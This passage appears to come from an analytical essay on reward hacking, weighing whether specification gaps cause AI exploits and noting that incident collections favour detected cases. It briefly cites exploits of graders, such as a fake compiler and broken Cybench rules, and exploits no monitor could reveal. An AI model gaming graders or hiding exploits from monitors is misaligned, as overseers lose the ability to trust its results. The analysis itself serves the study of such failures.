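Most of the incidents that Krentsel and colleagues collect involve a requirement gap. They chose the incidents to illustrate their framework and explain requirement and model gaps, so the proportion is weak evidence of how common each gap is.

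The answer also depends on how much a complete specification includes. If it includes every fact about the environment and every check that the grader must make, nearly any exploit involves a missing specification, so the claim that missing specifications cause exploits is true almost by definition. The fake compiler and the broken Cybench rules are counterexamples to that claim if a complete specification includes only what the designers want.

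"Usually" is therefore a judgement from selected cases, and the selection favours exploits that someone detected. These records would not include an exploit that no available test or monitor could reveal. If undecidability matters in practice, it most likely matters for exploits like that.
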